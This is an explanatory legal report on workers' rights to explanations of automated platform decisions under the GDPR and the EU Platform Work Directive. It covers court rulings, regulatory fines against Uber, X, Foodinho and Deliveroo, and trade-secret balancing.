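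The Vienna judges had good reason to want a check, because the information sent to CK showed that her credit was very good, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. In February 2022 they asked the Court of Justice whether people have a right to enough information to verify what a company tells them, and what happens if that information is a trade secret.

The Court of Justice put CK's case on hold until it had decided SCHUFA, the ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if the final decision depends heavily on it. This mattered for CK because the agency had calculated her score, but the phone operator had turned her down. She could therefore ask the agency for an explanation, and the agency knew how the score worked. By the same reasoning, a driver whose platform buys fraud scores from a supplier may have a claim against the supplier.

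### What the explanation must contain

The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in a form they can understand. The judges based this on the right to contest an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, Metikoš (2025) considers that this rules out the theory that companies need only describe their systems in general terms.

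A company can't meet the standard by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but it can't refuse to explain a decision by saying that its system is too complicated. The person must be able to tell which of her data the software used. The Court suggested that a national judge might accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result.

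Irion and colleagues conclude from the judgment that a company can't tell a user that their account broke the rules without saying when or why, because that leaves the user nothing to dispute.

The Court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK could still get her personal data, including the profile the agency had created, through the ordinary right of access. She was also entitled to an explanation of why the assessment used against her differed from the one the agency had sent her.

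### A sample explanation

Suppose Samira's platform also gives each driver a monthly reliability score, and its software suspends anyone below 60 for two weeks. The software starts every driver at 70 points and adds 0.2 for each completed trip. It takes off 3 points for each accepted trip the driver cancels, 2 for each late pickup, and 5 if the driver's average rating is below 4.85. In September Samira completes 150 trips, cancels nine, arrives late seven times and has a rating of 4.82. Her score is 70 + 30 − 27 − 14 − 5 = 54.

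The platform could send her this letter:

> Our software suspended your account on 1 October because your reliability score for September was 54. It suspends every driver who scores below 60. No employee took part in the decision. The software used four facts about your work in September. You completed 150 trips, which raised your score. You cancelled nine trips after accepting them, which lowered it most. You arrived late for seven pickups, which lowered it about half as much. Your average rating of 4.82 lowered it slightly. If you had cancelled seven trips instead of nine, or arrived late four times instead of seven, the software would not have suspended you. A perfect rating alone would not have changed the result. We attach the dates of the cancellations and late pickups. If any date is wrong, or any cancellation or late pickup was not your fault, you can reply to this letter, and an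 employee who can lift the suspension will review it.

This would probably satisfy the Court. Samira learns which data the software used, how they affected the result and what would have changed it. She can also act on this information. If she cancelled two of the nine trips at the riders' request, she knows that proving this should be enough to end the suspension.

The letter reveals little of the formula because it shows whether the outcome would have changed, but not the new score. Samira can work out that each cancellation lowers her score by at least 3 points, because two fewer would have gained her at least the 6 points she needed. If one fewer would not have been enough, the deduction is less than 6. She doesn't learn the exact deduction or the starting score. If the platform had added that seven cancellations would have brought her to exactly 60, she could have divided 6 by 2 and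 found the weight.

Most drivers could follow this formula, so the Court's objection to complex formulas hardly applies. To withhold the formula, the platform has to rely on trade secrecy. It may well want to do so, as many companies regard the weights they give to different factors as highly sensitive, according to the law firm Bristows.

In April 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority published more detailed draft guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of explanations for fully automated decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority planned to issue the final version later that year, according to its workshop announcement in CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

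### Who reads the disputed material

When a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, the Court requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Under this procedure, called confidential court review or in camera review, the company no longer decides whether its own claim is valid, but it can defend the claim without showing the material to its opponent.

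Under the judgment, national judges must balance the right to data protection, which isn't absolute, against other rights in proportion. They can limit access only when necessary to protect the other interest, and if they can inform the person without harming that interest, they should. The judgment also repeats the GDPR's warning against refusing all information.

In Samira's case, a judge might read the formula and decide that the letter is enough for her to contest the suspension, so the platform can keep the weights secret. But suppose the platform then accepts that two cancellations were not her fault, recalculates her score as 57 and keeps her suspended. A judge who has the formula can see that the score should be 60 and correct the mistake without telling Samira how many points a driver loses for a cancellation.

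The Austrian statute failed because it excluded access "as a rule" where a trade secret was at stake. The Court held that a member state cannot decide the balance in advance, because EU law requires judges to weigh the interests case by case. The Dutch provision that Uber and Ola relied on is in a stronger position, since it allows a refusal only as far as necessary and proportionate.

Confidential review puts the person who can't read the material at a disadvantage. Samira can't point out a false sentence in a document she has never seen. The Vienna court had asked what someone in her position must receive, at a minimum, when the judge knows more than she does, but the Court of Justice set no separate minimum for that situation. The Trade Secrets Directive guarantees more access in lawsuits over stolen secrets. When a judge restricts access to a document, at least one person from each side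 and their lawyers must still be able to see it. National courts could adopt that arrangement and let a driver's lawyer or a technical expert read the formula under a duty of confidence.

### X's redacted log

In an Amsterdam case, the judges read the disputed text for themselves. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, posted a link on X to a news article that contained the term "child porn". According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X's software flagged the post as a possible breach of its policy against child abuse, and X hid his account without telling him. He found out when other users said they couldn't find it. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that, in a related case under the EU's Digital Services Act, the court ruled that X had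 acted unlawfully by silently removing him from search suggestions.

Mekić made two access requests within days and went to court in November because he found X's answer inadequate. In July 2024 the district court ordered X to explain the automated decision, including the factors it took into account. X also had to give him information about the "reputation scores" and labels attached to his account, and about Guano, the internal system that records its monitoring actions on each user. The court gave X one month to comply and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day after that.

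In August, X offered Mekić some information on condition that he sign a confidentiality agreement, and he refused. Such an agreement can keep a document from competitors, but it may also prevent a user from comparing his treatment with other people's or discussing it in public. X then asked the court to lift or reduce the penalties, saying it had done all it could. The court declined in March 2025, finding that X could comply and had chosen to provide only limited information. Mekić had told X that he would not collect the penalties for the time being.

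X released the Guano notes but blacked out large parts of them, citing trade secrets in its content moderation, spam filters and advertising system. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that he had received about 10% of his data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided to read the unredacted notes and examine each part separately. It ruled on 14 April 2026. The results below are from ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026).

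| Part of the notes | The court's reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation labels, such as "not suitable for work" | X pointed to a general risk but couldn't show why this user's labels would help anyone get round its systems | Disclose |
| Advertising labels | They showed only a level of reliability and left the system's logic untouched; X's commercial interest was not weighty enough | Disclose |
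| Spam filter labels | There were few of them, some were out of date, and X hadn't made a concrete risk plausible | Disclose |
| Account security data | They hardly differed from what Mekić already knew | Disclose |
| Technical data | X offered only generalities | Disclose |
| Employees' names | These are other people's personal data, and Mekić said he didn't need them | Withhold |
| Exact times of automated actions | They show how quickly the systems respond, which could help people who run bots | Give the day, withhold the time |

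Most of this dispute was about a copy of Mekić's data, whereas CK wanted an explanation, but the same kind of balancing applies to both. According to ICTRecht, X usually lost because it couldn't say what harm would follow from showing a particular passage to Mekić. For the timestamps, X did describe a specific harm, and the court found a way to avoid it while still letting Mekić know on which day X had acted.

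The court also disagreed about the timestamps with Irion and colleagues, who had supported Mekić on appeal and regarded dates and times as everyday information. They were mainly considering whether the log was a trade secret. A precise time that is useless to a rival company can still help someone test how fast a filter reacts to spam.

A ride-hailing platform might try to use this part of the ruling against Samira. According to her log, the software raised her fraud score at 19:12 and the platform closed her account at 19:30. If the platform gave her only the date, she would lose some of her best evidence about whether a person had read her file. A closure one second after the score changed would almost certainly be automatic, while a gap of 18 minutes leaves time for a person to review the case. Mekić didn't need the times to prove that software had flagged his post, because X had already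 told him that it scans posts automatically. A driver who has to prove that a decision was automated has a much stronger claim to the times. A court could protect the fraud system by disclosing only the interval between the two events.

Companies can fairly complain that justifying each redaction is a lot of work. X had to defend the redactions in one user's log part by part, and a large platform may receive thousands of requests. ICTRecht advises companies to record, for every item they black out, why disclosing it would pose a concrete risk. This takes less work if the same items recur. A platform could decide once to remove employees' names from every log, then spend its time on the few passages that raise a new problem.

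Soon afterwards, members of the Dutch lower house asked in written questions (Tweede Kamer, 2026) whether the data protection authority should analyse the ruling's consequences for individual users, and how anyone would make sure that X complied this time.

### How often the secrecy argument succeeds

X's defeat fits a wider pattern. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) surveys cases on this right before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. In his commentary on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, Metikoš writes that companies often cite trade secrets and third parties' privacy to resist giving an explanation, but that judges seldom accept either argument.

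The security argument has been more successful in at least one case. In September 2024 the District Court of The Hague accepted the bank Bunq's claim that customers could use an explanation to avoid its fraud detection. Bunq could also argue that this would undermine its duties under Dutch financial supervision law. A ride-hailing platform that looks for fake trips is mainly protecting its own money, so it may find the case harder to rely on. It could still argue that fraud raises costs for honest drivers and passengers.

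People who sue may have stronger claims than those who give up. Even so, the pattern suggests that a company relying on a broad claim of secrecy is likely to lose if the other side persists.

### Delay

Seeking an explanation can take years. CK won a final ruling in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still waiting for the Vienna court to apply the Court of Justice's answers. Mekić waited two and a half years from his first request to the appeal ruling. Metikoš fears that confidential review will lengthen these delays, because data protection authorities and courts are already overloaded and a company can gain time by sending them its material. He suspects that only the most determined and patient people will get an explanation. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, also worries that the balancing could hinder accountability,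 and argues that trade secrecy should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases.

Without confidential review, a judge has to trust the company's description of the material or order its release without knowing what it contains. In Mekić's case, the court read the notes and could then reject most of X's claims while protecting the two kinds of detail that deserved it. The delay caused by review is a good reason to set deadlines and to make companies give the undisputed part of an explanation at once. Samira's platform could send her its whole letter while a judge considers whether she may also see the weights.

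### Explanations that people can't verify

Another objection is that a company that willingly explains a decision chooses what to include, and has an interest in satisfying the person without exposing its own mistakes. In *A Procedural Sedative* (2025), Metikoš warns that people may accept a reassuring account that does little to help them challenge the decision. He objects to the Court's treatment of technical information for the same reason. CK might not understand a formula, but a computer scientist working for her could use it to test what the agency had told her.

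Samira's letter shows how serious the problem is. Suppose the software had ignored her rating and instead taken off 5 points because she declined low-paid trips. Her score would still have been 54, seven cancellations or four late pickups would still have saved her account, and a perfect rating would still have made no difference. The platform could therefore send her the same letter. Its statement that her rating had lowered the score would be false, but she could not tell from the rest of the letter, and she would never learn that the platform had punished her for refusing badly paid work.

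An explanation of a complicated model may be unreliable even if the company is honest. Metikoš points out that several contradictory explanations can fit the same model, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who prefers to call explanations of such models "approximations". Like her, he thinks that organisations should use simpler models for important decisions, so that the models can be described accurately. A company might reply that a more complex model catches more fraud. It would then need to show that the improvement is large enough to justify decisions it can't reliably explain.

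Metikoš concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. That goes a little too far, because the Court required an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a platform that sent Samira the false letter would be breaking the law. But his criticism is right about evidence. The Vienna judges had asked whether the person must be given enough information to check that it is true, and the Court's answer does not require that.

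The Court also requires confidential review only when a company claims that something is secret, so a company that sends a plausible but false letter without making that claim doesn't trigger it. The recipient can still complain to the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the company. The recipient can also ask a court to appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. But someone has to suspect a problem first. CK had reason to, because the agency sent her an excellent credit score after a phone company had turned her down for a €10 contract.

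## What have regulators obtained from platforms, and what have they punished?

CK and Mekić each needed years in court to test what a company had told them. A data protection authority can investigate more directly, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its work and inspect the company's premises and equipment. The article contains no exception for trade secrets. Instead, the regulation requires the authority's staff to keep what they learn confidential.

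The Dutch authority has used its powers against Uber several times. Three of its fines grew out of a single complaint from France.

### The French drivers' complaint

On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 21 Uber drivers. Another 151 drivers joined later. According to CNIL, the complaint concerned the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside Europe and its automated decisions to disconnect them.

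The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment leads a cross-border case and consults the others. The Dutch authority split the complaint into separate decisions. One of them, in 2024, imposed a €290 million fine for sending drivers' data to the United States.

### €10 million for information that was hard to use

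The first decision, dated 11 December 2023, concerns how Uber answered access requests and the information its privacy statement gave drivers (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023).

A driver who wanted her data had to open "Help", then "Account and app issues", then "Legal concerns", before the menu mentioned personal data. Uber argued that drivers used the app every day and could find the request form even if it took six clicks. It also argued that a small screen needs layered menus. The authority accepted the need for layers but thought the form belonged under an obvious heading such as "Privacy". Uber introduced a "Privacy Center" in February 2022, which ended this breach.

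Uber answered data requests with CSV files, which store a table as plain text with commas between the values. In France and the Netherlands the comma is also the decimal mark, so a spreadsheet program may show each row as a single line of text. Uber replied that CSV files, unlike PDFs, allow further analysis. The authority did not object to the format, but held that Uber should have explained how to open the files properly. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faulted Uber's PDFs because software couldn't easily read them. Together, the two decisions require data that both a union's analyst and an ordinary driver can use.

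Uber also sent a 26-page guide to the values in the files, in English only. Uber said that French drivers had to take a licensing exam that tested basic English. The authority found that a candidate could pass with only four correct answers out of 20 in the English part if their other marks were good enough. Even a driver who did have basic English could read menus and timetables, but not a technical guide to telematics data.

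The remaining breaches concerned the privacy statement:

- Uber did not give usable criteria for how long it kept data. It said that a full list would add tens or hundreds of pages. The authority agreed that criteria would do, but found that "as long as necessary" didn't let drivers work out any period.
- It did not name the countries outside Europe that received the data, or explain the safeguards adequately. Uber objected that it would have to list all 72 countries where it offered its app.
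- It did not expressly mention the right to transfer one's data to another service.

The authority considered these breaches to be of low seriousness. About 120,000 Uber drivers were active in Europe at the time, but it saw no sign of substantial harm, and Uber had given some information on most of the points. It set two fines of €5 million each, one for the handling of access requests and one for the privacy statement. Each was 0.42% of the maximum possible fine of €1.19 billion. Together, the fines equalled about three hours of Uber's 2022 turnover of €29.75 billion.

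Uber argued that the GDPR doesn't specify the number of clicks, the file format or the level of detail, so a fine would punish it for breaking rules it couldn't have foreseen. Trade secrecy was not at issue, and none of the breaches concerned the logic of Uber's software. With every correction made, a driver would have found the form sooner and understood the spreadsheet, but would still not have known how Uber matched trips or calculated fraud scores.

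### €825 million for automatic deactivations

The Dutch data protection authority issued its decision on automated deactivations on 17 August 2026, more than six years after the complaint, and announced it four days later. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover incidents between 2018 and 2022.

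Uber's software tracked drivers' driving and their customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when ratings were too low, and made the deactivation permanent if ratings stayed low. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. "There was no human assessment here," the authority wrote in a statement that Paganini (2026) reproduces in *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

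The authority found that the deactivations violated Article 22, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the deactivations, contrary to Article 13. That article requires a company to tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data, so a driver shouldn't have to make an access request to learn that software can suspend her. The authority added that Uber had since stopped both violations.

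Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that staff reviewed such cases before any permanent closure, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority maintains that software alone permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber told DutchNews that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently by automated means alone. This would suggest that it once did, which may be inconsistent with what it told Reuters, but a journalist's paraphrase is not enough to settle the matter.

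On fraud, Uber and the authority may be describing different decisions. Suppose the software suspends Samira at 19:12 and an employee permanently closes her account the next afternoon. Uber could truthfully say that a person decided to close the account, and the authority could truthfully say that software alone suspended her. The employee's review doesn't undo the suspension, which kept her from working that evening. This may also explain why Uber described a two-person review in the Amsterdam lawsuits while the authority found no human involvement in temporary suspensions.

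A platform has a legitimate reason to suspend drivers before investigating, because a driver who is inventing trips can keep collecting money until someone reviews the case. But the length of the suspension matters, since a driver suspended for a week loses a week's income. Uber says suspensions are "usually brief", but neither Uber nor the authority has published the distribution of their lengths, so outsiders can't judge how many drivers waited for days.

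#### Was the fine disproportionate?

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and points out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count covers only one year of the period and one reason for deactivation. It excludes all the drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, probably a much larger group. The authority has not published its own total.

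Uber also objects that the authority "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). This is a fair reason not to treat the decision as evidence of how Uber treats drivers in 2026, but it is a weaker argument against the fine, since a company could otherwise escape punishment by changing its system during a slow investigation.

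The amount depends on Uber's size as well as on the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the cap was roughly €1.78 billion. The fine came to 46% of that, or slightly less than a week's turnover. The public summary doesn't divide the sum between the two breaches, but in 2023 each fine was below half a percent of the maximum. The contrast shows that the authority regarded drivers' loss of income as much more serious than their difficulty using a menu.

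Uber has appealed, and it is also contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. Large GDPR fines are often reduced or overturned. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found companies had overturned or were still challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since the regulation took effect. An appeal court will probably have to examine the dispute about permanent deactivations, and it might accept the findings but reduce the fine.

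#### Secrecy in the second case

None of the public accounts of the 2026 decision mentions a trade secret defence. The two sides disagreed about whether humans were involved, how many drivers were harmed and how large the fine should be. The Next Web noted in August that neither the authority nor Uber had published the full text, so Uber may have raised secrecy in an unpublished passage. From what is known, the fine doesn't clarify how much of a fraud formula a platform may withhold.

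Secrecy did matter in another way, because suspended drivers couldn't tell whether an employee had played any part in the decision. The French drivers had tried to obtain data about the decisions with help from PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group. Those attempts eventually led to the investigation, which allowed the authority to find out whether employees had been involved.

### Italy: inspecting the scores that allocate work

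Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, examined how the software worked in more detail. Its best-known cases concern food delivery, where platforms use scores much like those in ride-hailing.

On 10 June 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho gave each of its roughly 19,000 riders an "excellence score", which determined who could book working hours first. The score drew on customer and restaurant ratings, completed orders and work at busy times. Riders with low scores might find the best hours already taken, which reduced what they could earn even without being dismissed.

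The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly told riders how the system worked. The company also had no adequate safeguards to make sure that the scores were accurate, and no procedure that let a rider reach a human being and contest a result. The order therefore dealt with the design of the system as well as with what riders could read about it. Foodinho had to:

- check that the data it used were accurate and relevant, including chats and calls with customer service, locations, and estimated and actual delivery times
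- prevent unfair or discriminatory use of customers' and restaurants' feedback
- give riders a way to obtain human intervention and challenge decisions.

The authority allowed 60 days to begin correcting the breaches and another 90 days to finish the work on the algorithms. Publishing the formula alone would not have satisfied it. If customers rated foreign-born riders lower for the same service, the score would still pass that bias on to the booking system, even with the formula public. A rider who read the formula would know that ratings counted but could not show the pattern from his or her own file, because the company holds the records needed to test for it.

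In July 2021 the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million in a case involving about 8,000 riders. It criticised the lack of transparency in the systems that assigned orders and booked shifts. It also found that Deliveroo recorded riders' locations every 12 seconds, far more often than it needed to assign an order, and kept a large amount of other data, including messages to customer service. Like Foodinho, Deliveroo had to verify regularly that its algorithms were not producing distorted or discriminatory results.

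Foodinho's second fine suggests that one set of regulatory orders may not be enough. A rider, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022, and the platform then sent an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante opened an investigation and fined the company €5 million in November 2024. It again criticised the excellence score and the automatic assignment of deliveries, because riders still lacked a proper way to obtain human review. It ordered Foodinho to rewrite the message that riders receive on deactivation, and banned it from using facial recognition to check their identity.

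The Garante publishes detailed orders, so riders and researchers can learn from a public document what went into the excellence score, which Foodinho had not properly explained to the people it rated.

### The United States: who else may see the agency's data?

American agencies often receive detailed records because a company needs their permission to operate. The dispute is then over whether the public or another party may see those records.

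The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses Uber and Lyft, required them in 2013 to file annual reports that included where riders requested trips, whether drivers accepted the requests, how many hours drivers worked and what complaints they received. A footnote in the same decision made the reports confidential. For years, residents could not see the figures the state had collected to check whether drivers avoided particular neighbourhoods.

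The commission removed this presumption in March 2020. Until then, a company could rely on the footnote without giving any reason. For later reports, a company that wants secrecy has to identify the information and justify the claim. It could still argue, for example, that a trip's exact time and starting point would identify a passenger.

In *Lyft v. City of Seattle* (2018), Washington State's supreme court had likewise required the companies to justify secrecy, even for data that were probably trade secrets. The agencies in both states already had the data, so the rulings didn't address whether the companies had to provide them.

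#### Uber's refusal to provide assault reports

Uber refused to give the Californian commission one set of records, the details of sexual assaults connected with its trips in the state. In December 2019 the company had published a safety report that counted thousands of such assaults across the United States. An administrative law judge at the commission then asked for details of the Californian incidents, including when and where they happened and how to contact the people involved.

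Uber objected that handing over this information would violate survivors' privacy and could traumatise them again. RAINN, an American organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence, also opposed the request. The objection was not commercial, and Uber had stronger grounds for it than for most claims of confidentiality, because a person who reports an assault to a company hasn't agreed to a call from a state investigator.

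The judge answered that Uber could file the material under seal and replace names with codes. This removed much of the risk of publication, but an investigator who wanted to speak to a survivor would still have needed to find out who she was. In December 2020 the judge proposed a $59 million penalty for Uber's continued refusal, with possible suspension of its licence.

A year later the commission approved a settlement. Uber paid a $150,000 fine and another $9 million, most of it for a state victim compensation fund and the rest for work on safety. It also agreed to give the commission anonymised information about assaults and harassment, so the commission could examine how often incidents occurred and how Uber responded without receiving survivors' names. The parties could have agreed on this much sooner, since the judge had suggested replacing names with codes before proposing the penalty.

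#### Checking a company's public claims

Agencies sometimes disclose internal figures because they contradict a company's advertising. In January 2017 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, announced that Uber would pay $20 million to settle charges that it had exaggerated drivers' earnings. Uber had claimed that the median driver in New York earned more than $90,000 a year. The agency put the median at $61,000 and alleged that fewer than 10% of drivers in the city earned the advertised amount.

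Uber settled, so no court tested the figures, but the case still shows why aggregate records are useful. A New York driver who earned $58,000 could not tell from her own account whether she was unlucky or typical. The agency could answer that question by publishing one number, without revealing how the software set fares.

### What an inspector can find that a driver can't

Samira's account was closed 18 minutes after her fraud score rose. An employee might have read her file in that time, but the software might equally have a built-in 18-minute delay.

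An inspector could obtain the same two times for 10,000 closures. If the gap is 18 minutes in nearly every case, including at four in the morning, the platform is almost certainly using a timer. If the gaps range from five minutes to two days, people are probably involved, and the inspector can check how often they clear drivers flagged by the software. Samira could not learn this from her own data, even if the platform answered her in full, and a union's pooled logs would show little about the drivers staff had cleared.

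Inspectors can also compare the written policy with the software that was running on a given date, question the employees who are supposed to review cases, and test whether errors fall more heavily on one group. They can do this even if no driver has identified the problem. This matters because nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions, the Dutch authority found in 2026, according to PPC Land.

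The drawback is that drivers can't decide when an inspector comes or what the inspection covers. According to figures that PPC Land attributes to the European Data Protection Board, the Netherlands imposed a fine in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. A driver whom Uber's software suspended in 2018 waited eight years for the finding that the suspension was unlawful. Fines also go to the state rather than to drivers. PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for drivers, its founder told Reuters.

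Drivers who might join that action still lack some of the most useful facts. The authority has established that the software deactivated drivers without human review, but it hasn't published how many, how long the suspensions lasted, how often the suspicion of fraud was wrong, or what rating was low enough for a driver to lose access. Some of those details, such as a fraud threshold still in use, may deserve protection. Publishing the number of drivers wrongly suspended between 2018 and 2022 would not help anyone cheat in 2026, and it would let a court and the drivers judge whether Uber's figure of 126 is a fair measure of the harm.

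## What must platforms now tell workers by statute?

Several legislatures have tried to make platforms explain their software even when there is no lawsuit or investigation. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put it into effect.

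The Platform Work Directive removes an obstacle that drivers met in Amsterdam, where the GDPR's right to an explanation covered only decisions that software made alone. The Directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people who work through platforms. If an employee closed Samira's account after looking at her fraud score, the platform would still have to explain the decision. Most of the Directive's rules on these systems also protect self-employed drivers, and they apply to work done in the EU wherever the platform has its head office.

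### What drivers learn before anything goes wrong

Article 9 requires platforms to describe their systems in writing and in plain language. For monitoring systems, they must disclose what they track, why and how they track it, and who receives the data. For decision systems, they must disclose:

- the kinds of decision that the software takes or supports
- the kinds of data and the main parameters it uses, and their relative importance
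- how a driver's personal data or behaviour influences the decisions
- the grounds for suspending or closing an account, or for refusing to pay for work.

Drivers receive a concise version by their first working day, again before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also ask for a comprehensive version. Applicants must receive information about recruitment software before the selection begins.

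This is close to what the Amsterdam court ordered in 2023, but drivers would no longer have to sue for it. For Samira's monthly reliability score, the platform would have to tell her that completed trips, cancellations, late pickups and ratings all count, and that a cancellation counts for more than a late pickup. It could withhold the exact deductions of 3 and 2 points. The text leaves unclear whether the platform must also reveal that it suspends drivers who score below 60. A platform could argue that the "ground" for suspension is a low score, and a driver could reply that she can't tell what a low score is without the number.

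Platforms reasonably worry about having to give advance notice of changes. A company that tests several pay formulas a month may have to announce each one, which could alter drivers' behaviour during the test and alert competitors. The duty is lighter if a change leaves the main parameters and their order of importance unchanged. But a company that switches from paying mostly for distance to paying mostly for predicted demand would have to tell drivers beforehand. Drivers have an interest in knowing this before they accept the next week's work.

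Drivers also gain a right to take their ratings and reviews with them. Platforms must provide free tools for this and, if a driver asks, send the data directly to someone else. The recipient could be a competing platform, according to the Directive's recitals. Samira could start at a rival with her 4.82 average instead of no history, although the transfer must respect the data rights of riders such as Lena.

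### Decisions about accounts

Under Article 10(5) of the Directive, a human must make every decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The Directive has none of the GDPR's exceptions, so it would rule out the automatic temporary suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined Uber.

A platform can object that fraud doesn't stop at night. If Viktor makes €8 on each fake trip and completes ten before an employee looks at his account, the platform loses €80. If 200 accounts do the same, it loses €16,000. But the platform can reduce this loss by keeping staff on duty overnight or by withholding bonuses on suspicious trips until someone checks them.

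The rule's scope is less clear. The recitals define restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. A platform might therefore need a human decision before its software stops offering airport trips to a driver with low ratings. But employees could not approve each of the thousands of matches a platform makes every minute, so courts will have to distinguish ordinary matching from a restriction.

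Article 11 entitles drivers to an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, including suspensions, closures and refusals to pay, the platform must send written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Samira's platform closed her account at 19:30, so under this rule it would have had to send her those reasons by the end of that day.

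Samira could then ask for a review, and the platform would have two weeks to send a precise and substantiated answer. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. The deadline for correction is oddly drafted as two weeks from "the adoption of the decision". If that means the original closure, and she asks for a review ten days later, the correction is due before the answer. National legislators could avoid this by counting the two weeks from her request.

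Article 11 also has a large exception for "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, which has its own rules for traders who reach consumers through online intermediaries. A platform could argue that a self-employed driver is such a trader. The driver could answer with a 2017 Court of Justice ruling that Uber's service in Barcelona was a transport service, not merely an online intermediary. In 2020, however, the same court treated a Romanian app for licensed taxi drivers as an online service. A self-employed driver's right to an explanation under the Directive may therefore depend on how much the platform controls the trips.

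### What representatives can see, and who pays the expert

A typical driver has neither the time nor the training to examine a description of a matching system. Workers' representatives get the comprehensive version without having to ask, before the platform introduces a system or significantly changes working conditions. They also receive the platform's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of its data processing.

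At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems' individual decisions affect people, including whether they receive equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation and receive the results. The evaluation may be difficult because Article 7 forbids platforms to use their automated systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin, health or union membership. A platform that wants to know whether its fraud checks affect one ethnic group more than others may have to ask drivers to volunteer their ethnicity. The people who oversee the systems for the platform must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for using it.

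Article 13 also requires platforms to consult representatives on new systems and substantial changes. The representatives may choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's proportionate costs. This could greatly help a small union facing a company with hundreds of engineers.

Only people in an employment relationship have the right to consultation. Representatives of self-employed drivers can receive the system descriptions, the evaluation results and the impact assessment, as far as these concern the protection of personal data, but they have no right to an expert at the platform's expense. A platform with 180 office staff and 9,000 self-employed drivers might argue that it does not have to pay for an expert at all because it employs fewer than 250 workers.

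The Directive requires countries to presume that a driver is employed if the facts show direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. The facts to consider include the use of automated monitoring and decision systems. A description of these systems obtained under Article 9 could therefore help drivers prove that they are employed, which would give them the right to consultation. This gives platforms a reason to describe their software as vaguely as they can, apart from any concern about competitors or cheats.

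Article 17 covers aggregate records. Platforms must give authorities and representatives the number of people working through the platform and their status, and, on request, average weekly hours and average income among those who work regularly. The article doesn't require platforms to disclose take rates or the number of closed accounts. Averages can also mislead. If nine drivers earn €300 a week and one earns €1,800, the average is €450. Representatives can ask for "additional clarifications and details", and it would be sensible to request the median first.

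### How the Directive treats trade secrets

The Directive's articles don't mention trade secrets, and Article 9 has no exception for them. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, a disclosure that EU law requires is lawful. A platform therefore can't refuse to name its main parameters simply because they are valuable. It has a stronger case for withholding its exact weights or code, because Article 9 doesn't require it to disclose them.

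The Platform Work Directive applies the arrangements of a 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees. Under that directive, representatives may have to keep information confidential, and national law must let employers withhold information in specific cases where, by objective criteria, sharing it would seriously harm the business. A platform might use this exception to limit what it tells representatives during a consultation. It would be harder to justify using it to shorten the list in Article 9, which imposes a separate duty.

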